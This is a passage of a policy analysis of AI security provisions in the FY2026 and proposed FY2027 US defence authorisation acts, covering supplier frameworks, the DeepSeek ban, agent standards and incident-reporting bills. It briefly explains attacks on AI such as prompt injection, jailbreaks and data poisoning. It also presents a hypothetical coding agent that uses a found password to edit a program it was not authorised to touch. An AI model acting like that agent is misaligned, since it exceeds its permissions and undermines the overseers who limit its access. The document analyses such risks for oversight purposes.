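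*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 18 June that the proposal's backers intended to add it to the fiscal 2027 defence package. This kind of provision tends to pass in defence bills because it follows a recent scare and has no obvious opponents. CISA already does the work, so a statute could take effect immediately, as FedRAMP's did.

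Codification would stop a later administration from deciding that the catalogue was not CISA's responsibility. It would do less to prevent a repeat of April 2025, when a contract nearly ran out. A defence authorisation act can give CISA a duty, but the money comes from separate spending laws, and someone at the agency still has to sign the next contract in time. To address this, an amendment would have to require CISA to arrange a renewal or a successor well before each contract ends.

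## The AI security provisions of the 2026 defence act

President Trump signed the defence act for fiscal 2026, Public Law 119-60, on 18 December 2025. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act. Many of them push the military to adopt AI faster, but two others deal mainly with security. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a policy for protecting its own AI. Section 1513 required it to write security requirements for the companies that supply AI, but set no deadline. Almost a year later, the Pentagon does not appear to have published either, and no supplier seems to have any obligations under section 1513.

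### A policy for the Pentagon's own AI

The defence secretary had until 16 June 2026 to "develop and implement" a department-wide policy on AI security, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The policy must address seven threats, including prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks and serialization attacks. In model extraction, an attacker queries a model until they can build a copy of it. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its limits. In a serialization attack, a saved model file contains malicious code that runs when somebody loads it. The policy must also set training requirements for staff and standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems.

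By 31 August the secretary also had to report to the two armed services committees on how well the department's security practices worked. Congress asked about gaps in the department's defences, the risks from AI software that staff used with or without authorisation, and any further legal powers it needed. Congress also asked whether commercial products could protect AI systems while they were running.

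Section 1512 binds only the department, and Congress dealt with suppliers separately. The policy would still affect a supplier if a purchasing office changed its contract terms to match.

### A framework for suppliers

Congress broadly defined the technology that suppliers must protect. The definition reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers any AI or machine learning system that the department acquires, along with all the components involved in developing and deploying it. These include the source code, the model weights, the training data, details of the training methods and the software for testing whether the system is trustworthy. The breadth makes sense because a thief who copies the weights from a developer's servers gets the same model that the Pentagon bought.

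The definition of who must protect it is narrower. A "covered entity" is one that has a contract "or other agreement" with the department under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system. The Pentagon often buys new technology through agreements called other transactions, which fall outside most purchasing rules. Its $200 million deal with OpenAI in June 2025 was one. A DFARS clause would not automatically apply to such a deal, so the department would have to write the security terms into the agreement.

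The framework must cover cybersecurity and physical security. Congress listed insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering by an adversary, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and their data. It also asked for staff training, continuous monitoring, procedures for reporting incidents, and an evaluation of the monitoring products on the market.

Protection must be proportional to the harm that would result if someone stole or tampered with the technology. The department must give priority to the most capable systems, since these are likely to attract the most capable attackers. For the top tier, Congress wanted protection similar to that of national security systems, which handle classified information, intelligence work or the command of forces. A commercial developer in that tier might have to guard its model weights almost as closely as the military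 guards its own secrets. Congress also wanted any extra requirements at this level to suit all the department's software where feasible, with special components for AI, so the provision could also change the rules for ordinary software suppliers.

The framework must, "to the maximum extent feasible", draw on NIST's security publications and extend the department's existing schemes, including CMMC. The secretary must then amend DFARS "or take other similar action" to bind suppliers. This wording leaves the department more choice than Ferraro's reading, in which the AI requirements must go into both DFARS and CMMC. Outside assessments under CMMC are suspended, so the department could argue that extending the scheme is no longer feasible and choose another route.

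The secretary must also weigh the benefits of any requirement against its costs, including slower development and use of AI. Congress listed costs and benefits to the department, national security and American technological leadership, but not costs to suppliers. Suppliers' costs therefore seem to count only if they lead to higher prices, fewer bidders or slower work.

Basumallik and colleagues doubted that the department would give security due weight, citing Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's declaration that "speed wins" in the AI strategy he issued on 9 January 2026. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, was more hopeful. He agreed that the strategy accepted more risk than the act, but he thought cybersecurity was one area where Congress and the Pentagon appeared to agree, since Hegseth had included secure use in his definition of responsible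 AI. The suspension of the CMMC checks in July fits Basumallik and colleagues' view better, though the department could value security and still dislike certification.

The only deadline in section 1513 is 16 June 2026, 180 days after enactment, for an update to Congress on implementation. The framework must contain timelines and milestones, but Congress set no deadline for the department to finish it.

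Congress was firmer elsewhere in the same part of the act. Section 1511, on contracts for senior officials' secure mobile phones, requires measures including encryption and continuous monitoring, and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* gives the deadline as 90 days. Section 1509 limits the money for a military command-and-control programme until the secretary delivers a framework to guide investment in it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). By contrast, the department loses no money under section 1513 if it never finishes that section's framework.

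### What the text requires of agents

Section 1513 covers agents through its definition of AI, although its operative text does not mention them. Congress took the definition from the defence act for fiscal 2019, and it includes an "intelligent software agent" that pursues goals by planning and acting. Section 1512 uses a different definition, from a 2020 law, that covers machine-based systems whose decisions influence "real or virtual environments". This would also include an agent that edits files or sends payments.

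Both sections cover agents but contain few of the measures an agent needs. The table compares the sections with the baseline for the invoice-paying agent, plus protection of the model's weights.

| Measure | Nearest wording in sections 1512 and 1513 |
|---|---|
| An identity of its own | None |
| Least privilege | None |
| A log that the agent cannot alter | Standards for auditing and monitoring (1512); continuous monitoring (1513) |
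| Human approval of risky actions | None |
| Tests with hostile input | Standards for testing, and protection against prompt injection (1512) |
| A way to halt the agent | None |
| Incident reports | Incident reporting procedures (1513) |
| Protection of the weights | Protection against theft, with weights named in the definition (1513) |

The department has the power to fill the empty rows. Its framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of AI security, and the NIST publications it must draw on already contain rules on identity and access. But the department could produce a framework with little in it about agents and still claim to have followed the text.

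Congress included prompt injection in the list for the department's internal policy but not in the list for suppliers. The supplier list is not exhaustive, so the omission does not prevent the department from requiring suppliers to address prompt injection. But if a supplier objects, the department cannot point to a line in section 1513 that plainly calls for the requirement.

A more serious problem is that section 1513 measures risk by theft and tampering. Those measures suit a frontier model with valuable weights, but the danger from an agent depends much more on which systems it can access. An agent built on a modest, freely available model might score low on both, because nobody needs to steal the model and an injected instruction does not alter it. If that agent can change the code of a military logistics system, an injection could still do great damage. The department could cover injection,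 but only by choosing to read "tampered with" broadly.

Both sections also seem designed to counter attackers. Section 1512, for instance, calls for standards that protect AI systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". That description does not easily fit an agent that exceeds its task with no attacker involved, as in the incidents that several AI companies disclosed in 2026.

### The ban on DeepSeek

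Section 1532 is modelled on the Huawei ban and required much less work from the department. Congress named two Chinese companies, the AI developer DeepSeek and its funder, High Flyer. By 17 January 2026, thirty days after the signing, the secretary had to order their AI removed from the department's systems, and contractors had to stop using it to perform Pentagon contracts. The ban also covers successor models and the AI of companies in which High Flyer owns at least 20 per cent, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*. The secretary can grant waivers case by case, for example for research or mission-critical functions.

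For contractors, section 1532 is narrower than the Huawei ban, because they can still use DeepSeek for work unrelated to a Pentagon contract.

The act required the secretary only to consider guidance against other AI companies that are based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, are under those countries' influence or are on certain US government lists. Contractors must stop using such a company's AI only if the secretary finds that it poses a national security risk and issues the guidance. Summaries by WilmerHale and the Congressional Research Service make the ban sound wider, describing it as extending to AI from those four countries in general.

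For example, Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, one of the lists that section 1532 uses. The listing makes Alibaba's AI eligible for a ban under that section but does not itself impose one. In July 2026 a federal court in California ordered temporary relief from a separate restriction on companies that share a lobbyist with a listed firm. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) told contracting officers to apply that relief but to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for all other purposes.

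Contractors therefore need to know where their AI came from, and the law firm Freshfields advises them to check both its origins and its ownership. DeepSeek has released the weights of many of its models, so other companies can retrain them and sell the result under a new name. The act covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek and its successors, but does not define how much retraining would make a model somebody else's.

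### One coding agent's path to an enforceable duty

Suppose a company with forty employees sells a coding agent that reads a software project, writes changes and runs the tests. The company rents the underlying model from a large developer. An Army office wants to use the agent on its logistics software.

If the agent sends some of its simpler jobs to a DeepSeek model, the ban in section 1532 requires the company to stop that for the Army's work. This duty has applied since January 2026 and did not depend on a new regulation. The section contains no penalty, so it would have to be enforced through the contract or, if the company lied about its compliance to get paid, through a fraud suit.

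Section 1513 takes much longer to reach the company:

1. The department writes the framework. Congress told it to seek the help of industry and academia, so the company may be able to comment, but it has no duty yet.
2. The department amends DFARS or takes similar action. This tells purchasing offices what to put in their contracts.
3. A contracting officer includes the new clause in a request for bids. The company can still decline to bid.
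4. The company signs the contract. The government can now withhold payment or end the contract if the company fails to comply.

The duty becomes enforceable only at the fourth step. By early December 2026, the department did not appear to have completed the first step. If the Army had already bought the agent, the department would also have to change the existing contract, which usually requires the company's agreement.

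An older rule, the existing DFARS clause, might bind the company sooner. If the Army's code counts as controlled unclassified information and the company keeps it on its own systems, the clause requires the company to meet NIST's 110 security requirements, even with the outside CMMC checks suspended. NIST wrote those requirements for ordinary computer systems, but they cover "processes acting on behalf of" users, which companies must identify and limit. A coding agent is such a process, so the company would have to control what its agent can do on the company's own network, though the clause would do much less to limit what the agent does on the Army's network.

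The Department of War's contracting memorandum on the CMMC suspension shows how quickly the second step could happen. It was a class deviation, which changes purchasing rules for the whole department without first amending the published regulation, and it took effect immediately. The department could presumably add an AI clause in the same way, and the words "other similar action" in section 1513 seem to allow this. However, procurement law normally requires public notice before a change that imposes significant costs on contractors.

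Even a signed clause might not bind the large developer that holds the weights. That developer rents its model to the coding company and has no agreement with the Pentagon for this sale, so it does not appear to be a covered entity. Section 1513 does not mention subcontractors. The department would have to make the coding company pass the duty on, and a firm of forty people has little power to dictate terms to a frontier developer. Section 6601 requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states and to share it with private companies, but they do not have to follow it.

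### The assessment team and the steering committee

Section 1513 covers how suppliers protect AI, while section 1533 covers how the department itself assesses the models it uses or plans to buy. A team under the Pentagon's chief AI officer must write a standard method for these assessments, covering performance, testing, documentation, ethical principles and security, including FedRAMP. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) gives four deadlines. The department had to set up the team by 1 June 2026 and must choose offices to lead on particular uses of AI by 1 January 2027. The team must finish the method by 1 June 2027, and the department must assess all its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028. The department must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each stage. The team ends on 31 December 2030, after the department has named a successor.

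A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users in the department each year and could cause serious harm if compromised. Systems still in research or testing are exempt. A trial of the coding agent with 200 Army programmers would therefore not need the compulsory assessment, even if the agent could change important code. Basumallik and colleagues similarly point out that the most powerful frontier systems may have only a few users. They add that new frontier models come out many times a year, while the department has until June 2027 just to finish its method.

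That timetable may already lag behind the department's purchases. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave Hegseth 120 days, until early October, to revise procurement so that the department could adopt the most advanced models quickly. That deadline was about eight months before the assessment method was due.

Section 1535 created the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to prepare for AI systems more advanced than any that exist. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair it. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the committee must study "agentic algorithms" and propose ways to keep human decision making, including people's ability to override an AI system. These duties come closer to the empty rows in the table than anything in sections 1512 or 1513, but the committee can only study and recommend. Its report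 to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, and the committee ends eleven months later.

Basumallik and colleagues worry that the committee could become a formality. Congress gave it no staff or budget and required it to meet only once every three months, so it may have met just three or four times by the time it reports. Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the plans, and Basumallik and colleagues suggest that even one persistent member of Congress could keep the committee focused.

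### What the department delivered in 2026

| Provision | Task | Deadline | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1532 | Remove DeepSeek and High Flyer AI | 17 January 2026 | Ban in force by statute |
| 1535 | Set up the steering committee | 1 April 2026 | No announcement by 30 June; none apparent since |
| 1533 | Set up the assessment team | 1 June 2026 | None apparent |
| 1512 | Security policy | 16 June 2026 | None apparent |
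| 1513 | Update to Congress | 16 June 2026 | None apparent |
| 1512 | Report to Congress | 31 August 2026 | None apparent |
| 1513 | Framework and contract rule | None | No draft apparent |

A lack of public evidence does not prove that the department missed these deadlines. It can send reports and updates to the committees without publishing them, and a security policy may be too sensitive to release in full. Congress ordered the publication of only one of the documents these sections require, the unclassified part of the steering committee's report, so outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished policy is late.

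Suppliers, however, have to see a contract rule before they can follow it. The July class deviation revised the part of DFARS on information and supply chain security, where an AI security clause would naturally go. The memorandum lists the executive orders, the court ruling and the other instructions that it carries out, but not section 1513.

The department issued other rules on AI during the year. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed guidance on AI-assisted software development on 31 August, and it took effect eight days later (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The guidance covers the kind of work the coding agent does, but it governs how the department develops software and is not the contract rule that section 1513 calls for. In October the department's head of contracting policy sent purchasing officials a memo on AI, but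 its subject was President Trump's demand for "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral models (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The office that would normally write a section 1513 clause could evidently produce AI purchasing guidance, but it did so first for a presidential priority.

Section 1512 also asks for training that teaches staff to find weaknesses in AI. In November, Vincent (2026) reported on the department's training plans in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*. Such training could teach staff to use AI in their work without teaching them to find its weaknesses. The next day, the department announced that the office whose chief leads the section 1533 team would become the Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*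 (2026).

### Supporters and contractors

Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deceptive behaviour, welcomed the provisions six days before the president signed them. Its *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) argues that security rules also help keep models under human control. Someone who poisons a model's training data could make it pursue goals that its commanders never intended, and the danger grows as the military gives models more access. Rules against poisoning and tampering would make this harder.

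The argument is sound for models that an attacker has corrupted, but it doesn't cover a model that acquires bad goals in ordinary training. To address that risk, Apollo recommends testing models for scheming before the military buys them and comparing the results with failure rates officials set in advance. The team under section 1533 could adopt such tests, though Congress did not require them. Apollo develops such tests, so it could benefit if they were adopted.

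Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for section 1513, says the section "closes a dangerous gap" and will give suppliers a commercial reason to build in security from the start. Ferraro, who advises contractors, expected the Pentagon's requirements to influence the wider market and perhaps become an industry standard. This wider influence seems most plausible for the protection of weights. A thief needs only the least protected copy of a model, so a developer that gave the Pentagon a separate, well-guarded copy would still have to protect all the others. It could more easily reserve other measures, such as stricter logging, for its military customers.

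None of this will happen until the requirements are in contracts, and contractors have reasons to be wary of them. Ferraro warned that many contractors had been unprepared for CMMC despite its years of delay, and advised AI companies to follow the new framework closely. Nobody can estimate the framework's cost until the department decides what to include. The range of possible costs is likely to be wide, since protection similar to that of a national security system would cost far more than a few extra controls on a coding agent.

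Overlapping rules may trouble smaller suppliers as much as the cost of any one rule. The coding company could face the existing information-security clause, the DeepSeek ban, an assessment under section 1533, the neutrality guidance and eventually a section 1513 clause. Even the current rules are hard to follow. After the department revised its class deviation for a third time, Hive Systems' *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028* corrected a rumour that the department had delayed CMMC by years. In August an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, argued that the department was creating a "legal minefield" for AI contractors even as it removed rules.

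The CMMC task force might reduce the burden, but its instructions conflict with a large new set of AI requirements. In its request for comments, the task force said it would use the answers to "definitively reduce" costs for small, medium and "non-traditional" companies, according to the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy. Many AI start-ups are non-traditional companies. According to SC Media, Davies has also said that CMMC should be more dynamic and rely less on assessments at a single point in time. That would suit AI, because a three-year certificate is poor evidence that an agent is secure when its model changes every few months. It would also fit the continuous monitoring that Congress asked for in section 1513.

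To limit duplication, section 1533 requires the assessment team to write procedures for accepting other agencies' assessments of a model. Section 1513 has no similar requirement, so unless the department adds one to the framework, the coding company could pass a civilian agency's security review and still have to prove the same things to the Army.

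## The 2027 defence bill and the proposal on large AI contractors

The defence bill for fiscal 2027 was Congress's first chance to fill the gaps in sections 1512 and 1513 of the 2026 act, which contain little about AI agents and set no deadline for the supplier framework. The Senate armed services committee's June draft had two sections on AI agents and another on what large AI contractors should report to the Pentagon. But by 9 December 2026 the House and the Senate had introduced rival versions of the bill, and Congress had not passed it.

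### How one bill became two

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence bill on 4 June. The debate was politically charged, partly because of the war with Iran, according to Roll Call (2026, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*). The Senate committee sent its own bill to the full Senate in mid-June. On 14 July Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in protest against the war (ABC News, 2026, *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war*). Eight days later the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212, largely on party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

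Negotiators spent the autumn on a compromise and hoped to pass it in the second week of December. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called the negotiated text. The committee said the text was based on its own June bill and the bill the House had passed, which suggests that the full Senate never passed its own version. Within hours Mike Rogers, who chairs the House committee, introduced a different text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). According to Political Wire's *GOP in Disarray as Defense Bill Deal Unravels* (2026), Politico called the double introduction unprecedented and said it was unclear what had caused the split or how the chambers would resolve it.

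Much other legislation now depends on the defence bill. Besides the military provisions, the House text contains a State Department act, an intelligence act, a water projects act and the Fix Our Forests Act. If Congress passes none of this before its term ends on 3 January 2027, it all lapses and sponsors have to start again in the new Congress.

Support in both chambers doesn't guarantee that a provision will reach the final act. Republicans in both chambers voted to rename the Defense Department the Department of War, which President Trump wanted, yet neither December text contains the change (Cole, 2026, *Competing defense bills emerge*). The AI security provisions have less powerful backers, but probably also fewer determined opponents. The most ambitious are in the Senate committee's June bill, and the negotiators may have changed or removed any of them since.

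### Agents in the Senate committee's bill

Section 1641 of *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is about building "an ecosystem for use of artificial intelligence agents at scale and speed", and section 1642 is about "security standards and framework for Department of Defense agents". The committee evidently wanted the Pentagon to adopt agents quickly and to have rules for them.

Section 1642 is a better basis for standards than section 1513, which measures risk by theft and tampering, because standards for the department's own agents could start from what an agent can do on a military network. If they cover agents the department buys as well as those it builds, the forty-person company that wants to sell the Army a coding agent would have to meet them before the agent could work on the logistics software. The standards would also be the natural place for measures missing from sections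 1512 and 1513, such as a separate identity for each agent, least privilege and a way to halt it.

Section 1652 concerns a "functional bill of materials" for AI, which is a list of a system's components. For the coding agent, it might name the underlying model, the tools the agent can call and any other models to which it passes work. The list would help the Army enforce the ban on DeepSeek, since a contracting officer might otherwise not know that the agent sends its simpler jobs to a DeepSeek model. Its accuracy would depend on the company's honesty and its knowledge of its own suppliers.

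The committee also tried to reduce duplicate security reviews. An official has to authorise a system before it can run on a military network, and different offices often check the same protections again. Section 1622 would make the default "inherited" controls, which are protections a system receives from the platform it runs on. For example, if the coding agent ran on a cloud platform whose login and logging systems the department had already approved, an Army official would have to write down a specific technical or mission reason before assessing those systems again.

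This would save the company time without weakening the checks on the agent itself. The platform's controls show which account made a change, but not whether a hidden instruction in a file led the agent to make it, so officials could still test for that. Another part of section 1622 could make it harder for the military services to require such tests. The department's chief information officer would have until 1 October 2027 to issue standard procedures, and the chief information officers of the Army, Navy and Air Force could not add requirements without that official's written approval. If the standard procedures omitted tests with hostile input, the Army would need that approval to add them to its authorisation process.

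### The House's pilot of data security tools

Section 234 of Rogers's December text would create a pilot programme for "automated data security posture management technologies for artificial intelligence systems". These tools search an organisation's storage for sensitive data, label it and show which people and programs can open it. The Senate committee's June bill has no section with this name, so the pilot probably came from the House.

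Such a tool could help apply least privilege to agents. It might show that the coding agent's account can open a folder of unit locations unrelated to its work, and an administrator could then remove the access before an attacker exploited it. The tool would do much less about an agent that misuses access it needs.

The pilot in section 234 lets the department test whether some products work, but it places no general duty on companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. This makes the section easy to accept, though it could easily be forgotten once the pilot ends.

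### A reporting duty in several forms

On 2 June, Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator from New York, proposed a much stronger duty in the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). A compulsory contract clause would require companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon to report thefts, attacks and worrying model behaviour. The defence secretary would decide which models count as frontier models.

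Two weeks later the Senate committee's bill included section 1634, "Insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors". An insider threat is a danger from someone with legitimate access, such as an employee who copies a model's weights for a foreign government. In the House, Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas drafted a purely voluntary version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

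In October Gillibrand and Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, put forward an 18-page bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. Vincent (2026) describes its requirements in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The bill's name closely matches the heading of section 1634, and Banks has said he worked on insider threat reporting in the defence bill (Fox, *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*). The October bill therefore looks like a second way to pass much the same proposal if the defence bill fails or negotiators remove the section.

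| | Gillibrand's June bill | Jackson's House amendment | Banks–Gillibrand bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Suppliers of models that the secretary designates as frontier models | Companies that develop, maintain or operate AI for the department and have access to the systems or related technical information | Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions |
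| Binding duty | Report incidents | None | Disclose security practices, certify the information and report incidents |
| Timetable after enactment | Clause in new contracts from day 30 and in existing ones by day 90 | Guidance within 180 days | Regulations within 180 days |
| Thefts and other serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | No duty | Report within 72 hours |
| Material vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour | Report within seven days | No duty | Report within seven days |
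| Keeping information current | Updates when important new facts emerge | No duty | Certification at least every 90 days |

Jackson's amendment would cover the forty-person coding company but impose no requirements on it. The guidance would deal with matters such as vetting staff, controlling access and detecting unusual activity, and the amendment expressly makes it voluntary for all contractors. The timetable is also odd, because the department would issue its first guidance within 180 days but would have a year to assess the risks that the guidance is supposed to reduce.

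The Banks–Gillibrand bill would bind far fewer companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers, so the $100 million threshold seems to be aimed at companies with contracts of this size. A $200 million contract under which the Pentagon has spent $40 million would meet the threshold only if it is measured by the contract's maximum value rather than the amount spent.

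Even for these companies, the only binding requirement would be disclosure. They would have to describe their security measures, who has access to the weights and the training process, any suspected incidents, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being prompted. The guidance on how to protect the models would remain voluntary. A developer could keep its weights on a poorly guarded server, describe the server accurately every 90 days and still comply in full. The Pentagon would then know about the weakness and could refuse to renew the contract, but would not have to. The framework under section 1513 is supposed to add a duty to protect the weights.

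Gillibrand's June bill would take effect sooner. If the president had signed both bills on 31 December 2026, her clause would appear in new contracts from 30 January 2027, and the department would have until 31 March to add it to existing ones. The regulations under the Banks–Gillibrand bill would not be due until 29 June. The March deadline might be hard to meet, because changing existing contracts usually requires the supplier's agreement.

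### A theft of weights

Suppose a developer has a $200 million Pentagon contract. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, a security engineer notices that an employee's account has copied several hundred gigabytes from a restricted server. At 3 p.m. on Wednesday, investigators confirm that the files were the weights of a model the Pentagon uses.

The developer has 72 hours from discovery to report, so the deadline depends on which moment counts as discovery. The report is due on Thursday morning if the 72 hours run from the engineer's first observation, or on Saturday afternoon if they run from the confirmation. Gillibrand's June bill largely settles the question by treating credible evidence of an attempted theft as an incident. Monday's observation would probably qualify, and the developer would have to send a first report before it knew everything that had happened. The regulations under the Banks–Gillibrand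 bill would need an equally clear rule, or companies would have a reason to delay confirming a suspected theft.

Reporting a theft of model weights can help the Pentagon even though it cannot recover them. A thief with a private copy can try thousands of hostile prompts on it without the developer noticing, and prompts that work on the copy will probably work on the Pentagon's version too. With early notice, the department could restrict what the model can access, watch for unusual requests and check whether any employee involved in the theft had worked on its classified systems.

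The existing DFARS clause requires defence contractors to report some cyber incidents within 72 hours. It mainly covers controlled information and the systems that hold it. The weights of a commercial model usually don't count as controlled information, so a developer could lose them without having to tell the Pentagon. The proposals would require the companies they cover to report such losses.

The quarterly certification adds a check. Suppose the developer had certified its information on 1 March and the theft took place on 10 March. By 30 May, it would have to certify again that its account of who had access to the weights was accurate and complete. An executive who signed that statement while hiding the theft could expose the company to a suit under the False Claims Act.

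### An agent that exceeds its permissions

Suppose the same developer sells the Army an agent that is allowed to edit only one logistics program. On 1 June a test keeps failing. The agent finds an old password in a configuration file and uses it to change a second program. Nobody has attacked the agent. The developer's monitoring flags the change on 3 June, but the staff treat it as an ordinary bug. On 24 June a review finds the same behaviour at other customers and concludes it is serious.

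As Vincent describes the Banks–Gillibrand bill, the company must report a problem within seven days of discovering that it is material, meaning important enough to report. The report would be due on 1 July. Under Gillibrand's June bill, the period starts when the company discovers behaviour that the department's guidance lists, or that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. An agent that uses somebody else's password on a military system would surely meet that test, so the report would be due on 10 June, three weeks earlier. The June wording is better because the company can't postpone the deadline by taking longer to decide whether the problem is material.

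The deadline may also depend on the cause of the behaviour. Gillibrand's June bill would give companies 72 hours to report manipulation of system prompts or of the material from which a model retrieves information, and seven days to report unauthorised autonomous action without an attacker. If a hidden instruction in a project file had led the agent to use the password, the shorter deadline might apply.

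Investigators may not know the cause within three days, so a careful contractor would report everything within 72 hours. The difference is also hard to justify by the danger, because a fault in the model may recur wherever the model runs, while an attacker's hidden instruction may affect one project. Still, the June bill would cover both cases, unlike the definition of a control incident in the joint guide from NIST, the NSA and CISA.

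The outcome changes if the forty-person company sells the agent and rents the model from the large developer. The small company's contract is worth far less than $100 million, so the Banks–Gillibrand bill would not require it to report. The developer might be covered because of its own Pentagon deals, but it can't report behaviour that nobody has told it about. Closing this gap would take a clause requiring smaller suppliers to report such behaviour to the developer or the department.

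None of these deadlines would stop the agent, but another part of Gillibrand's June bill is more relevant to doing so. Before the department could deploy AI for a "high-consequence" purpose, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the department had, as appropriate to the use, completed realistic tests, kept adequate logs, set up continuous monitoring and given operators clear procedures for shutting the system down. These requirements include several measures missing from sections 1512 and 1513. They would bind the department's own officials, so no supplier would have to agree to a new clause.

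The Army's coding agent might not count as high-consequence, though. The bill mentions "mission-critical logistics" in its definition of the term, but leaves it out of the list of uses that the secretary must designate. For the agent to count, the secretary would have to decide that a failure could cause serious harm, such as a major mission failure.

### Who gains from the reports

The two sponsors of the October bill give different reasons for it. Banks stresses foreign espionage and has raised concerns about Chinese nationals who work in American AI laboratories. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The combination probably helps the bill, since it can draw support from senators who care mainly about spies and from those who care mainly about unreliable models. The two motives also explain why a bill with "insider threat"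 in its title covers models that evade their own safeguards.

In May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their models on classified networks, and defence officials argue that AI must speed up military decisions. A reporting duty should fit this policy of rapid adoption better than CMMC did, because it needs no new profession of assessors and companies can start work without waiting for a certificate.

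Reporting requirements could also produce too many routine notices. Gillibrand's June bill lists "materially increased capability for cyber offense" among the behaviours that companies must report if they have not already disclosed them. Frontier developers release more capable models several times a year, so an ordinary release could trigger a report. Officials might then overlook a more serious notice, such as one about an agent using a stolen password. The bill does require the department to publish examples and explain what is material, and good guidance could remove much of this problem.

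The reports would also describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. The June bill would send each report to at least six parts of the government, including the NSA's AI security centre and Cyber Command, and a notice to both armed services committees within a week. It orders the department to protect this information, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Sending the technical details to one office and a short warning to the others would alert them just as quickly, with less risk of a leak.

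A harder problem is that both deadlines start when a developer discovers something. A developer that tests its agents thoroughly will find more problems and file more reports than one that rarely looks, so it may appear to be the less safe supplier. Congress could reduce this incentive to test less by requiring a minimum amount of testing, so that a company with few reports had at least looked for problems.

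The duty would also depend on the Pentagon remaining a customer. Anthropic held one of the four large contracts of 2025, but it fell out with the department in early 2026 over limits on the military use of its models and was not included in the May agreements. A developer that loses its contracts may no longer have to report to the Pentagon, even if its models are among the most capable. Foreign spies would have just as much reason to steal its weights. Requiring every frontier developer to report thefts would take a general law, or at least one that did not rely on military purchasing.

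### What would make the provisions last

Congress could put the reporting duty in the statute itself, as it did with the Huawei ban. The Banks–Gillibrand bill instead tells the department to write regulations within 180 days, but officials have missed such deadlines before, and contractors have no duty until the regulations exist. The statute could require every covered contractor, from a fixed date, to report a theft of weights within 72 hours, and leave the forms and definitions to the regulations. Late regulations would then be inconvenient but would not postpone the duty, and a memorandum could not suspend it the way one suspended the outside checks under CMMC. Congress would also have to say how to add up several smaller deals with one company, and make the duty cover other transactions as well as ordinary contracts.

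The standards for agents are less suited to this approach, because the department has to work out the technical detail. Congress can set one deadline for the standards and another for their use in contracts, and it can withhold money if the department misses either. The Senate committee favours this method. Section 355 of its bill, for example, would limit the Air Force secretary's travel funds until Congress received a briefing about a project at Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre. A similar limit tied to section 1642 would give officials a personal reason to finish the standards. The committees may be willing to impose one after a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, which Field (2026) described in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*.

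The pilot in section 234 needs to end with a decision on whether to adopt the tools across the department. Congress could set a test, such as whether the tools found excessive access that administrators had missed, and require the secretary to adopt them if they passed or explain in writing why not. The pilot might usefully lead to a permanent duty to review what each agent can access. If the statute set out that duty without naming particular products, it would still make sense after the department had replaced both the tools and the agents.

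## Secure-software and AI orders that later presidents reversed

A president can set security requirements without waiting for Congress to pass a defence bill. In May 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to buy only securely developed software. In October 2023 he told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest AI models report how they protected those models. President Trump revoked the AI order on the first day of his second term, and his budget office withdrew the software requirement a year later.

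The dates of these two policies, and of a Trump order on AI neutrality that is still in force, support only part of the case for executive policy. Its supporters argue that it is quick to make and easy to correct, and that it can include technical detail that would not fit in a statute.

### What suppliers had to sign

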